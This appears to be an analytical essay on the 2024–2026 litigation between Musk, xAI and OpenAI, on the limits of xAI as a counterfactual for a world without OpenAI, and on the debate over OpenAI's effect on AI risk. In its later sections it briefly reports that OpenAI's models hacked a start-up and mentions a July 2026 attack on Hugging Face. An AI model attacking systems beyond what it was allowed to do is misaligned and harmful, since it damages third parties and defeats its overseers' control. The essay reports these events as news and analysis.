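### The former employees and the attorney general

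Two days after OpenAI filed its counterclaims, twelve of its former employees asked to submit a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets outsiders give a judge their views on a case. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented them. They argued that OpenAI would violate its mission if the nonprofit gave up control. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had used that control as a selling point when recruiting, and that staff had relied on the promise. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said that he had lied to employees about agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company.

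The brief was some of the best support Musk had. Some of the twelve had already criticized OpenAI publicly, and Markov had moved to Anthropic, but none had an obvious reason to help xAI. However, they could describe only what OpenAI had promised its staff, not what it had promised Musk.

Bonta declined to join Musk's suit a few days later. His office wrote that it did not see how the suit served the public interest, and suggested that Musk might want OpenAI's assets for his own business. Declining did not mean that Bonta had judged OpenAI's plan lawful. He was already looking into the plan himself, and had little reason to share that work with one of OpenAI's competitors.

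### The trial and the verdict

Over the following year, most of the 26 claims dropped out of the trial. The judge dismissed some in May 2025, including one for breach of fiduciary duty, and left the antitrust claims for a later phase. That summer she let Musk continue with a claim for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else (Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*). In January 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft asked her to reject the charitable-trust claim without a trial. She found the evidence unclear and refused, noting Musk's assertion that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

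Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, the judge granted Musk's request to drop his fraud claims to "streamline" the case. He kept his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. Such claims are mainly for a judge to decide, so the jury could only advise her.

Musk still wanted as much as $134 billion, an order restoring OpenAI's status as a nonprofit research organization, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. That month he had also asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI complained that the remedies were a last-minute surprise and a "legal ambush". By the time of the verdict, Fortune (2026) put his demand at $150 billion.

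The trial lasted three weeks, and the jurors deliberated for less than two hours. The verdict form contained eight questions, the first of which were about whether Musk had sued too late, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, which usually runs from when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the harm. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives a cut-off date for each claim, based on when Musk sued each defendant.

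| Claim | Time allowed | Musk sued in | He was too late if he knew before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 3 years | August 2024 | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 2024 | August 2022 |
| Helping to break the trust, against Microsoft | 3 years | November 2024 | November 2021 |

The argument over timing was about which event counted as the breach. Musk had missed every deadline if it was the creation of the for-profit arm in 2019 or the exclusive licence that Microsoft obtained in 2020, but he had met them all if it was Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which he learned of in late 2022. Musk told the jury that he had realized OpenAI was becoming a business in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) suggested that the jurors were not persuaded, given the old tweets and emails in which he had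 already complained.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed these claims, including the one against Microsoft. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. She confirmed her decision in a written order two days later.

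Jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the form if they found the claims late, so they never considered whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether Microsoft had helped. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission. Musk went beyond the jury's findings when he wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" But the verdict did not clear OpenAI either, because the jury would have had to give the same answer if Musk was right about the betrayal and had waited too long to sue.

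### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said at once that he would appeal, but he had to wait because a party can usually appeal only after the whole case is over, and part of this one was still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 2026, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's legal review *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

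The jury's advisory role could complicate the appeal. An advisory jury makes the result look more legitimate, but its verdict has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeals court would therefore review the judge's own findings, which would be hard to overturn because appeals courts rarely reject a trial judge's view of what somebody knew and when.

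The competition claims are still open. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through the alleged restrictions on investors, the exclusive licence and exclusive supplies of computing power. On 10 June Gonzalez Rogers doubted that these claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. Swift and Wilts (2026) wrote in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk seemed to be the only private litigant so far to have broadly challenged the alliances between big technology companies and AI labs.

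On 1 July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. If mediation fails, he will help her manage the rest of the case, especially the antitrust claims. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* noted that OpenAI's counterclaims were also pending. Musk and xAI formally denied them on 10 August.

### The trade-secret suit

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging theft of trade secrets. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. On 15 June she dismissed the amended version without permission to amend it again (Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*).

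By then xAI's case depended on a single event. It alleged that Li had revealed how it trained Grok 4 during a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters. To show that OpenAI had encouraged a theft, xAI needed to establish that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, xAI asked the judge to infer this in several steps:

1. Li showed or read out a slide marked "confidential".
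2. OpenAI's engineers took the word to mean that the material was confidential to xAI, and not that Li had to keep the recruitment process secret.
3. They also understood that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive.

Each step had an innocent explanation, and xAI gave no facts to rule it out. Lin also held that a company does not unlawfully acquire a secret just by listening when a job candidate volunteers it. The ruling doesn't establish what Li told OpenAI or whether OpenAI used it, because the case ended before either side had to prove anything.

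OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI should never have sued. The court refused on 30 September because xAI's failed allegations were not objectively specious (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). xAI has appealed the dismissal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. While xAI was pursuing this case, Musk conceded in the Oakland courtroom that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, so each company could accuse the other of taking its work.

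### ChatGPT on the iPhone

Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software in 2024 so that the voice assistant Siri could pass questions to it. In August 2025 Musk threatened to sue Apple, claiming that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in the App Store. This was an exaggeration, since the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had topped the App Store's American chart that January.

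Two weeks later X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, for billions of dollars. They accused Apple of pushing X and rival chatbots down its App Store rankings, but they mainly objected to the ChatGPT integration. They argued that if only ChatGPT receives questions from hundreds of millions of iPhones, only OpenAI can learn from those questions, and chatbots such as Grok fall further behind. Apple and OpenAI answered that their partnership had never been exclusive.

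X and xAI settled with Apple on 14 September 2026 on undisclosed terms. The judge refused to let OpenAI see the agreement because he considered it irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. By then, Apple had fallen out with OpenAI and had sued it in July over Apple's trade secrets. The settlement may therefore reflect Apple's changed interests more than the strength of Musk's case.

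OpenAI has asked the judge, Mark Pittman, to rule in its favour without a trial. X and xAI replied on 21 October that a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive and how much of the market it closed off (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). On 17 November Pittman moved the trial to 15 March 2027 and told both sides to expect it to last no more than three or four days. According to Infobae, he had not yet ruled on OpenAI's request.

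### Charity or competition

Musk says he sued to make OpenAI keep a promise to the public. OpenAI says he sued to hold back a competitor, and its lawyer, Savitt, called the main case an attempt to sabotage one. The remedies Musk sought are a good test of these claims, because his lawyers could choose them freely and each would have helped a particular party.

| Remedy or offer | Benefit to OpenAI's charity | Benefit to xAI |
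|---|---|---|
| Paying damages to the charity | Very large | A weaker rival |
| Making OpenAI a nonprofit again | Full control, but much less access to capital | A rival that could hardly raise money |
| Removing Altman and Brockman | Depends on who would replace them | Disruption at a rival |
| Ending the alleged limits on investors | None | Direct |
| Buying the nonprofit's assets | $97.4 billion, but no more control of the lab | Direct, as one of the buyers |

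Musk's decision to give any damages to the charity is the strongest evidence for his account, because he gave up a claim to an enormous sum. The evidence would be stronger if he had made the offer in 2024 rather than in the month the trial began. He was by far the richest person in the world, so the money probably mattered less to him than the harm that paying it would do to OpenAI. Whatever his motives, the former employees' brief and the judge's refusal to throw out the charity claim show that the complaint had substance.

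The bid is the best evidence for OpenAI's account, because someone who mainly wanted to protect a charity would not normally try to buy its assets for a group that included his own AI company. The timing of the first suit also fits, since Musk tolerated the for-profit arm for almost five years and sued four months after releasing Grok. xAI's role as a plaintiff is weaker evidence than it looks, because antitrust law required an injured competitor. The court also denied OpenAI its legal fees in the trade-secret suit because it found xAI's claims good enough, so that suit was not simply harassment.

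In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, which was a large part of what Musk said he wanted. Toberoff said the same day that the suit would continue. That decision makes Musk's motives look suspect, but he had a reasonable argument that OpenAI had not conceded enough, because the new plan would still remove the cap on investors' returns at the nonprofit's expense.

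Both accounts can be true. Musk had complained about OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft in 2020, before he had a company that could profit from the complaint. By 2024, the same lawsuit could both satisfy his grievance and help xAI. The law usually leaves the enforcement of charitable promises to attorneys general, partly to avoid having a charity defended by someone who gains if it suffers.

### Did the lawsuits change OpenAI?

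In December 2024, OpenAI planned to become a public-benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. On 5 May 2025, it changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit arm, which would still become a public-benefit corporation.

OpenAI said it had made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It did not credit Musk, but it was unlikely to do so while suing him for harassment. Still, there are good reasons to think the attorneys general mattered more. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so either of them could have gone to court to block the change. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because SoftBank could cut a planned $40 billion investment by as much as half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Musk's trial was not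 due until March 2026, so he could threaten to undo the deal later, but the attorneys general could hold it up before the deadline.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California would probably have examined OpenAI's restructuring plan without Musk's involvement. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings was reviewing it by December 2024. Meta had asked California's Rob Bonta to stop it, and a coalition of California nonprofits petitioned him to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrote to both attorneys general with a similar request.

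Musk's suit still seems to have helped. Jennings told the court about her review in a filing in his case, and the twelve former employees filed their brief in the same case. In her March ruling, the judge said that the charity claim might succeed and that an unlawful conversion could harm the public. On 1 May she let much of the case proceed, and four days later OpenAI changed its plan. The timing may be a coincidence, since OpenAI must have been negotiating with the attorneys general for weeks. The attorneys general would probably have won some concessions without Musk, but his suit likely made it riskier for OpenAI to resist them.

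In October 2025 Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the final structure. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company, who must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. The foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The two attorneys general negotiated these terms without Musk's involvement.

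Musk's bid may have affected the price, but the figures don't show whether it did. The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October, well above the $97.4 billion he had offered. At the $300 billion valuation investors had put on OpenAI in the spring, the same stake would have been worth only $78 billion. The stake was worth more than Musk's offer mainly because OpenAI's value had risen so quickly, and the foundation also kept the control he had wanted to buy.

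The litigation also made OpenAI more suspicious of its critics. In 2025 it used the case to subpoena documents from several nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring, to find out whether Musk was funding them. One was Encode, a small group that had filed a brief supporting his request for an injunction. A sheriff's deputy served the subpoena on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. Calvin said that Musk had nothing to do with Encode's work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas.

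## What xAI can and cannot show about a world without OpenAI

OpenAI changed xAI far more than Musk's lawsuits changed OpenAI, which limits what xAI can show about a world without OpenAI. The severity of this limit depends on what "without OpenAI" means.

### Four versions of the counterfactual

*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, has a section headed "First, define the counterfactual outcome". The advice applies here because "a world without OpenAI" can mean at least four things: that nobody founded it, that Altman founded it without Musk, that Musk took it over, or that it never released ChatGPT.

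If nobody had founded OpenAI, Musk would probably have done very little at first. He had tried to buy DeepMind to keep it from Page, but he did not start a lab when the bid failed, and it was Altman who proposed OpenAI. Musk had never taken up AI "as a solo pursuit" before he launched xAI, according to *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023). Tesla would still have needed AI for its cars. But Musk would have been less likely to plan a lab for general AI there, because Sutskever would not have been writing to him about computing power and Karpathy would not have been at OpenAI for him to hire. He would most likely have founded a lab only after another company had shown there was a market, which could easily have been later than 2023.

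If Altman had founded OpenAI without Musk, it would have started with less money and much less fame. Musk gave more than a quarter of the donations it had received by 2021, and on the day of the launch he offered to call any recruit who seemed unsure. OpenAI might have failed without him, although other donors gave more than he did. If it had survived and released ChatGPT, Musk would have seen the same commercial opening in late 2022 and had the same fear of Google. He would probably have founded a company at about the same time. Any difference between that company and xAI would be the effect of the quarrel, because he could not have accused OpenAI of betraying him or sued it over his donations.

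If Musk had taken over OpenAI in 2017, or moved it into Tesla in 2018, he would have had no reason to found xAI. He set out the control he wanted in a September 2017 email, and Karpathy explained how Tesla was supposed to pay for the research. It is unclear who would have stayed. Brockman and Sutskever had refused to give Musk that control, and Brockman had considered quitting to start something new, so the two of them might have founded a rival company instead.

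If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, Musk would still have left its board and resented its deal with Microsoft. This counterfactual is the easiest to study because it matches what happened until November 2022. By then, Musk had been off the board for almost five years and had not started a lab. Without ChatGPT, he would probably have waited longer. Other companies might have waited too, since Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, reports that Google and Facebook hastily began developing their own products in response to ChatGPT.

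The usual defence of safety-motivated labs is that others would have built the technology anyway, with less care. For OpenAI, that defence depends on what would have happened if nobody had founded it, which is what "without OpenAI" means from here on. Musk's record provides less evidence about this scenario than about the others, because he was involved with OpenAI from the month it was proposed.

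### Why a consequence of OpenAI cannot serve as its control

The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let xAI's conduct be

X = f(M, E(O), R(O))

where

- O is 1 if OpenAI exists and 0 if it does not;
- M stands for founder traits, meaning Musk's beliefs, aims and ways of running companies, so far as they predate OpenAI or do not depend on it;
- E(O) is the state of the field, including the methods, safety practices, investors and competitors that xAI finds there;
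- R(O) is xAI's reaction to OpenAI, such as Musk's wish to build a chatbot that refuses less than ChatGPT.

Observable conduct is f(M, E(1), R(1)), because OpenAI exists. The comparison also requires the conduct in a world without OpenAI, which is f(M, E(0), R(0)). Only M is the same in both, and nobody knows how f combines its three inputs.

xAI cannot serve as a control group for a world without OpenAI. A control group has to be free of the treatment, and OpenAI made xAI both better and worse.

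Researchers can easily overlook such an influence. Suppose they want to know whether smoking in pregnancy harms newborns, and they compare only babies of the same birth weight. Smoking harms newborns partly by lowering their birth weight, so this comparison removes part of the effect they meant to measure. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) uses the term "overadjustment bias" for controlling for a variable on the causal path from exposure to outcome.

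The statistician Paul Rosenbaum, in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment* (1984), distinguished facts about subjects that were settled before a treatment from facts the treatment may have changed. If OpenAI is the treatment, Musk's warnings and investments before 2015 are facts of the first kind, and everything xAI has done is of the second. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias an estimate, because the adjustment removes part of the effect.

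But Rosenbaum did not rule out adjusting for later measurements in every case. Outside randomized experiments, researchers often lack some facts from before the treatment. A later measurement may be the only evidence of them, so leaving it out can also bias the result. Rosenbaum concluded that "no single course of action is appropriate for all such studies". xAI is a similar case because Musk had never run an AI lab before 2015, so there is no earlier record of how he would run one. xAI provides some evidence of that, although OpenAI also influenced how he ran xAI.

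Statisticians still argue about the general rule. Gelman (2009) describes how the computer scientist Judea Pearl pointed out an apparent contradiction in the advice of the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin recommended using all available information, but also told researchers not to control for variables that come after a treatment. Researchers can follow both pieces of advice if they use the later information and account for how the treatment affected it. For xAI, that means estimating how much it copied from OpenAI and how much it did out of opposition or haste.

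A safer method would rely on what Rosenbaum later called a "true covariate", a variable that describes subjects before the treatment. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) quote his view that there is in principle little or no reason not to adjust for one, though their paper is about cases where doing so can cause problems. Musk's record before December 2015 meets the definition. It includes an investment in DeepMind, a failed bid, public warnings and a donation to safety research, but no model, product or safety policy. OpenAI did not influence this record, but the record contains very little about how Musk would run a lab.

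### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone could score a company's safety effort from 0 to 10, and OpenAI gets 6 while xAI gets 3 (both scores are invented). A simple comparison puts OpenAI 3 points ahead.

OpenAI could have influenced xAI's score in three ways. Copying OpenAI's safety practices would raise the score, and racing to catch up would lower it. Both effects come through the state of the field, E. Opposing OpenAI, for instance by advertising fewer refusals, would also lower the score, and this effect is the reaction, R. Finding the score of an xAI that OpenAI had never influenced requires subtracting the gain from copying and adding back the two losses.

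| Invented scores | If xAI mostly copied | If xAI mostly opposed and raced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 6 |
| xAI as observed | 3 | 3 |
| Gain from copying | 2 | 0.5 |
| Loss from opposition | 0.5 | 2 |
| Loss from racing | 0.5 | 1 |
| xAI without OpenAI's influence | 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 3 − 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 5.5 |
| Gap without that influence | 4 | 0.5 |

The same two scores therefore fit both a lab that was far more careful than Musk would have been on his own and one that was hardly more careful at all. The observed gap is right only if the gain from copying equals the losses from opposition and racing. It is too small if copying had the larger effect and too large if opposition and racing did.

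In this example, the gap between xAI and OpenAI disappears if opposition and racing together lowered xAI's score by 3 points more than copying raised it. If the net loss was larger, an xAI without OpenAI's influence would have been more careful than OpenAI.

Real scores allow a rough version of the same test. In the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, OpenAI scored 2.28 and xAI 0.65. To explain the whole gap, OpenAI's existence would have to have lowered xAI's score by a net 1.63 points, which seems too much. xAI lost marks for having no visible safety team, publishing little and not answering the questionnaire. None of these is an obvious way to oppose OpenAI, although a company in a hurry might neglect all of them. Without OpenAI's influence, xAI would probably still have scored below OpenAI, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. Even the observed gap is not very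 stable, since xAI's score fell by 0.52 between December 2025 and July 2026.

Adding up the effects of competition with OpenAI assumes that they can be counted separately. If public criticism from rival labs caused xAI to publish its late system card for Grok 4, competition with OpenAI led to both the lapse and its correction, and it makes little sense to count them separately.

### In defence of the comparison

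One defence of using xAI as evidence is that people do not change much, so xAI shows how Musk runs an AI lab, whatever OpenAI did to the field. This argument works for some of his habits. Years before OpenAI existed, he had a rule against backing companies he did not run. He asked for initial control of OpenAI in 2017 and made himself xAI's only director in 2023. A lab he founded without OpenAI would very probably have answered to him alone. It would also probably have built its data centres before settling the permits.

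Musk's attitude to the danger of AI has been less stable. In July 2026, after years of public warnings, he told The Economist's editor-in-chief that he saw no way to stop AI's momentum, and that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it (*Elon Musk on AI* (2026) transcribes part of the interview). Asked about his earlier estimate of a 10-20% chance that robots would wipe out humanity, he said there was still a risk but he had decided to look on the bright side. According to MyJoyOnline, the interview took place the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up, so that attack had nothing to do with his mood.

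Musk also explained why he founded xAI. He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI, and both events had accelerated AI, which he had not intended. Since "all roads lead to acceleration", he said, he could be sad about it or "join the club". If that is true, OpenAI led him to accept acceleration, so that attitude is not a fixed founder trait, as this defence assumes. The story is convenient for him, because it presents founding a competitor as a kind of surrender. But he said something similar in July 2023, when he explained that he could do little about AI as a spectator. The defence still supports a fairly confident prediction about who would have been in charge, but a much weaker one about how careful he would have been.

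A second argument is that xAI proves a less careful builder can reach the frontier, as the founders of safety-motivated labs always feared. The evidence that xAI reached it is mixed. In June 2026 Hoffman called the company "a complete train wreck" at building large general models and said it was on its "third restart", Fortune (2026) reported. He was not a neutral judge, since he had backed two of xAI's competitors. Two weeks later xAI released Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, called it the "top non-Anthropic model", behind three of Anthropic's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). OpenAI released a new model that same week, so the ranking may have been out of date almost at once.

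On balance, xAI got close to the frontier with a weak safety record in a little over three years. This disproves the hopeful idea that only careful companies can build very capable AI, but it does not show that a careless company would have got there first. Karpathy had explained the difference between leading and following to Musk in January 2018, when he wrote that competitors could almost immediately re-implement any published advance. xAI began after OpenAI had shown what worked, and it drew on OpenAI's former staff, its models' outputs and the boom it had started. xAI's record therefore shows that once somebody else has found what works, a rich and determined founder can follow without being especially careful.

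The last, modest defence of using xAI as a comparator is that nobody can observe a world without OpenAI, so a flawed comparator is better than none. Whether this is right depends on how well people understand the flaw. A bathroom scale that always reads too high still gives an upper limit on someone's weight, but one that may be far off in either direction can make them more confident without making them better informed.

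The direction of the error is uncertain for xAI's overall safety effort, as the two columns of invented numbers show, but it is often clearer for single practices. xAI took much of the form of its safety framework from other labs, so without OpenAI it would probably have had a thinner framework or a later one. In that case, its actual framework is an upper limit on what Musk would have adopted by himself. For permissive image tools, the error is probably in the other direction, because xAI had a cautious rival that it could attack and win users from. Grok's record there is closer to a lower limit on how careful he would have been. These limits are useful, but each covers only one practice, and they cannot be averaged into a verdict on the company.

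Other companies can also serve as comparators, with different flaws from xAI's. DeepMind published research and sold itself to Google before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI cannot have affected what it did until then. But DeepMind's founders were worried about AI, which makes it a poor example of the careless "others". Google as a whole had the talent and money to build a chatbot before ChatGPT, but OpenAI had been publishing for years by then and may have influenced it. If several comparators with different flaws supported the same conclusion, it would be firmer than any conclusion based on xAI alone.

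### Whether xAI would exist, how Musk would run a lab, and what the field would do

People who use xAI as evidence often run together three questions, and xAI helps with them to very different degrees.

The evidence on what caused xAI's founding doesn't settle whether it would exist without OpenAI. If Musk would never have founded such a company without OpenAI, the term f(M, E(0), R(0)) has no value, and correcting for copying or opposition can't supply one. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study how a treatment affects quality of life after a year and some patients have died. They can compare how many patients survived, but those who died have no quality of life to measure.

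xAI is most useful as evidence of how Musk would run a lab. It is therefore most relevant to the scenario in which he took over OpenAI, where the aim is to predict his behaviour rather than an unknown competitor's. Even then, his lab in 2018 would have had no ChatGPT to imitate or mock, and he would have had different colleagues. Sutskever, Brockman and OpenAI's safety staff might have restrained him for a while, whereas by the spring of 2026 none of his co-founders remained at xAI.

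xAI provides very little evidence about how the whole field would have behaved without OpenAI, which is the question that matters most for judging OpenAI. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so without it Anthropic would not have existed in its present form, and Musk might not have founded xAI. OpenAI's researchers would have worked elsewhere, and Sutskever, who left Google to join OpenAI, might have stayed at Google. The result could have been a field with fewer labs and a much stronger Google, which is what Musk and Altman wanted to prevent in 2015.

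A field with fewer labs could have been safer. Wioletta Dziuda, a political economist at the University of Chicago, and her co-authors have modelled a race in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety and the winner gets an enormous reward. In the model, when more firms enter, each spends a smaller share on safety, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to do harm. Each firm might prefer a slower race, but none can slow down alone without falling behind. The model is a reason to care about the number of competitors as well as their intentions. It cannot measure how much harm one additional lab did, or determine whether a lab that cares more about safety would make up for it.

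Companies can also reduce the pressure by cooperating, but xAI has mostly stayed outside the existing arrangements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that xAI is not a member. Forum members do not share unreleased models with one another, but Musk proposed in his Economist interview that leading companies do so. They would hold a call every few weeks, and each would let its rivals examine a new model for a week or two before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company ignored a security problem. The proposal recalls Musk and Altman's hope in 2015 that many AI systems could check one another.

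### Judging Anthropic by xAI

xAI might be a better comparator for Anthropic. Musk did not found it in response to Anthropic, and for more than two years he hardly treated Anthropic as a threat. In September 2025 he wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes" for it. The Washington Examiner contrasts this with his post of July 2026, in which he called Anthropic the leader in AI and admitted, "I was clearly wrong".

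The counterfactual for judging Anthropic is also simpler. If Amodei and his colleagues had never founded it, but OpenAI had still existed, quarrelled with Musk and released ChatGPT, xAI would almost certainly exist in much the same form. Its opposition to OpenAI would be present in both worlds, so the comparison only has to exclude Anthropic's influence on xAI. At first, that influence consisted mostly of xAI copying Anthropic. xAI's safety framework followed Anthropic's example and borrowed its test for flattery. Without that example, xAI would probably have done somewhat less, so the observed gap between the two companies, 2.66 against 0.65 in the July 2026 index, may, if anything, understate Anthropic's effect.

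This advantage has been shrinking. By 2026 SpaceX was buying Cursor partly to compete with Anthropic's coding tools, xAI was advertising that it never switched users to a weaker model, and Anthropic was renting Musk's data centres. Evidence from 2023 to 2025 is therefore better for this purpose than later evidence.

If Anthropic had not existed, its researchers would probably have stayed at OpenAI or gone to Google, and its customers would have bought from those companies. xAI would not have taken its place. xAI is an example of how one less careful company behaves in a world that already has OpenAI, which is relevant to Anthropic's claim that careful labs should be at the frontier. But knowing what Anthropic changed would require knowing what OpenAI would have done if Amodei had stayed.

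### The argument over OpenAI's net effect

Critics said within days of OpenAI's launch that it would make AI more dangerous. Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, objected to the plan to share the technology widely. His essay *Should AI Be Open?*, also posted by the Future of Life Institute, imagines a world where atomic bombs are easy to build from materials nobody can control. Well-meaning leaders send instructions to every household so that no one country can monopolize the bombs, and within a week the world is in ruins. The person who warned Musk about openness in January 2016 linked to this essay. In his reply, Sutskever accepted much of the objection. He agreed that openness would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one and progress suddenly became very fast.

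Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw OpenAI's launch as a disaster. *Will AI save us or destroy us?*, by Markowitz, quotes him as saying that on that day he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive". He complained that OpenAI had ended the beginnings of cooperation over AI. Alexander later made a similar charge in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), writing that people worried about AI in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race. DeepMind was ahead, and they hoped it would go slowly and get everything right. Musk then founded OpenAI and, in Alexander's words, "murdered that plan".

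It is hard to say how much of a plan there was. The people who wanted to avoid a race did not run Google, Facebook or the chip makers, and Google had already bought DeepMind. The safety council Google set up afterwards met once, with Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's Eric Schmidt and Hoffman, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). The single meeting could mean cooperation was already failing. It could equally support Yudkowsky's view, since Musk and Hoffman were backing a competitor four months later, which gave Google little reason to hold another meeting.

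Hoffman defended OpenAI on other grounds. In *OpenAI and AI Futures*, he praised the researchers at the big company labs but called it "essential to have counterbalancing institutions as well". This is a version of the argument that persuaded Musk. It was more convincing while OpenAI was a nonprofit that published its research. Once OpenAI had Microsoft's money and a commercial product, it was another of the company labs it was supposed to balance, although its charity keeps formal control.

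Alexander's 2023 post set out the debate in most detail. He compared OpenAI's promise to be more cautious as its systems became more powerful to an oil company promising to take climate change seriously at some later date. His main charge was that OpenAI had reduced the time available to learn how to control AI. In 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AI far more capable than people around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, leaving eight years instead of a possible twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. Their forecasts also covered the whole field, so they cannot show how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

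OpenAI answered that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", because people and governments could get used to weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. Alexander replied that a company that believed this would wait after each release until society had adapted. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards. He then made three stronger arguments on OpenAI's behalf and rejected them all. Events since 2023, including some at xAI, let us partly check these arguments.

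The race argument assumes that careful companies have a lead over careless ones, perhaps two years, that they can use only once. Because researchers learn more about safety from advanced systems than from primitive ones, the argument goes, the careful companies should keep going at full speed now and slow down just before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander answered that nobody keeps a lead, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. xAI's experience is partly evidence against him, because it started from nothing and took until a year after ChatGPT's release to slightly surpass the first version. A lead over newcomers may last longer than a lead over Google. But by July 2026 even Musk thought Anthropic was ahead, so OpenAI did not keep the lead that the race argument requires.

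The compute argument concerns the period between an AI somewhat smarter than people and one vastly smarter. Researchers would want that period to be long so they could study dangerous systems that were still manageable. If they find efficient methods early, further progress depends on building larger computers, which is slow, expensive and easy for outsiders to see. If they delay, chips accumulate while easy improvements go undiscovered, and an AI that found those improvements itself could advance suddenly. Some people at OpenAI worried about this in its early years and called it a "hardware overhang".

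The argument is weak in assuming that computing power grows slowly, because ChatGPT attracted investors who paid for data centres on a new scale, including xAI's. The assumption that everyone would notice the growth has held up much better. Outsiders could count the generators at xAI's Colossus data centre, but this did not stop xAI from running them.

According to the fire-alarm argument, an AI will eventually do something frightening, and people will then take the danger seriously. It would be better for this to happen years before AI becomes uncontrollable than months before, and faster progress now might lengthen the interval. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the sort of event Alexander had described, though nobody died. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, called it a "wake-up call" and that some members of Congress demanded more regulation.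 OpenAI's pauses in training and the White House accord followed. People clearly took the danger seriously, but it is still unknown whether OpenAI's earlier speed gave them more or less time to respond.

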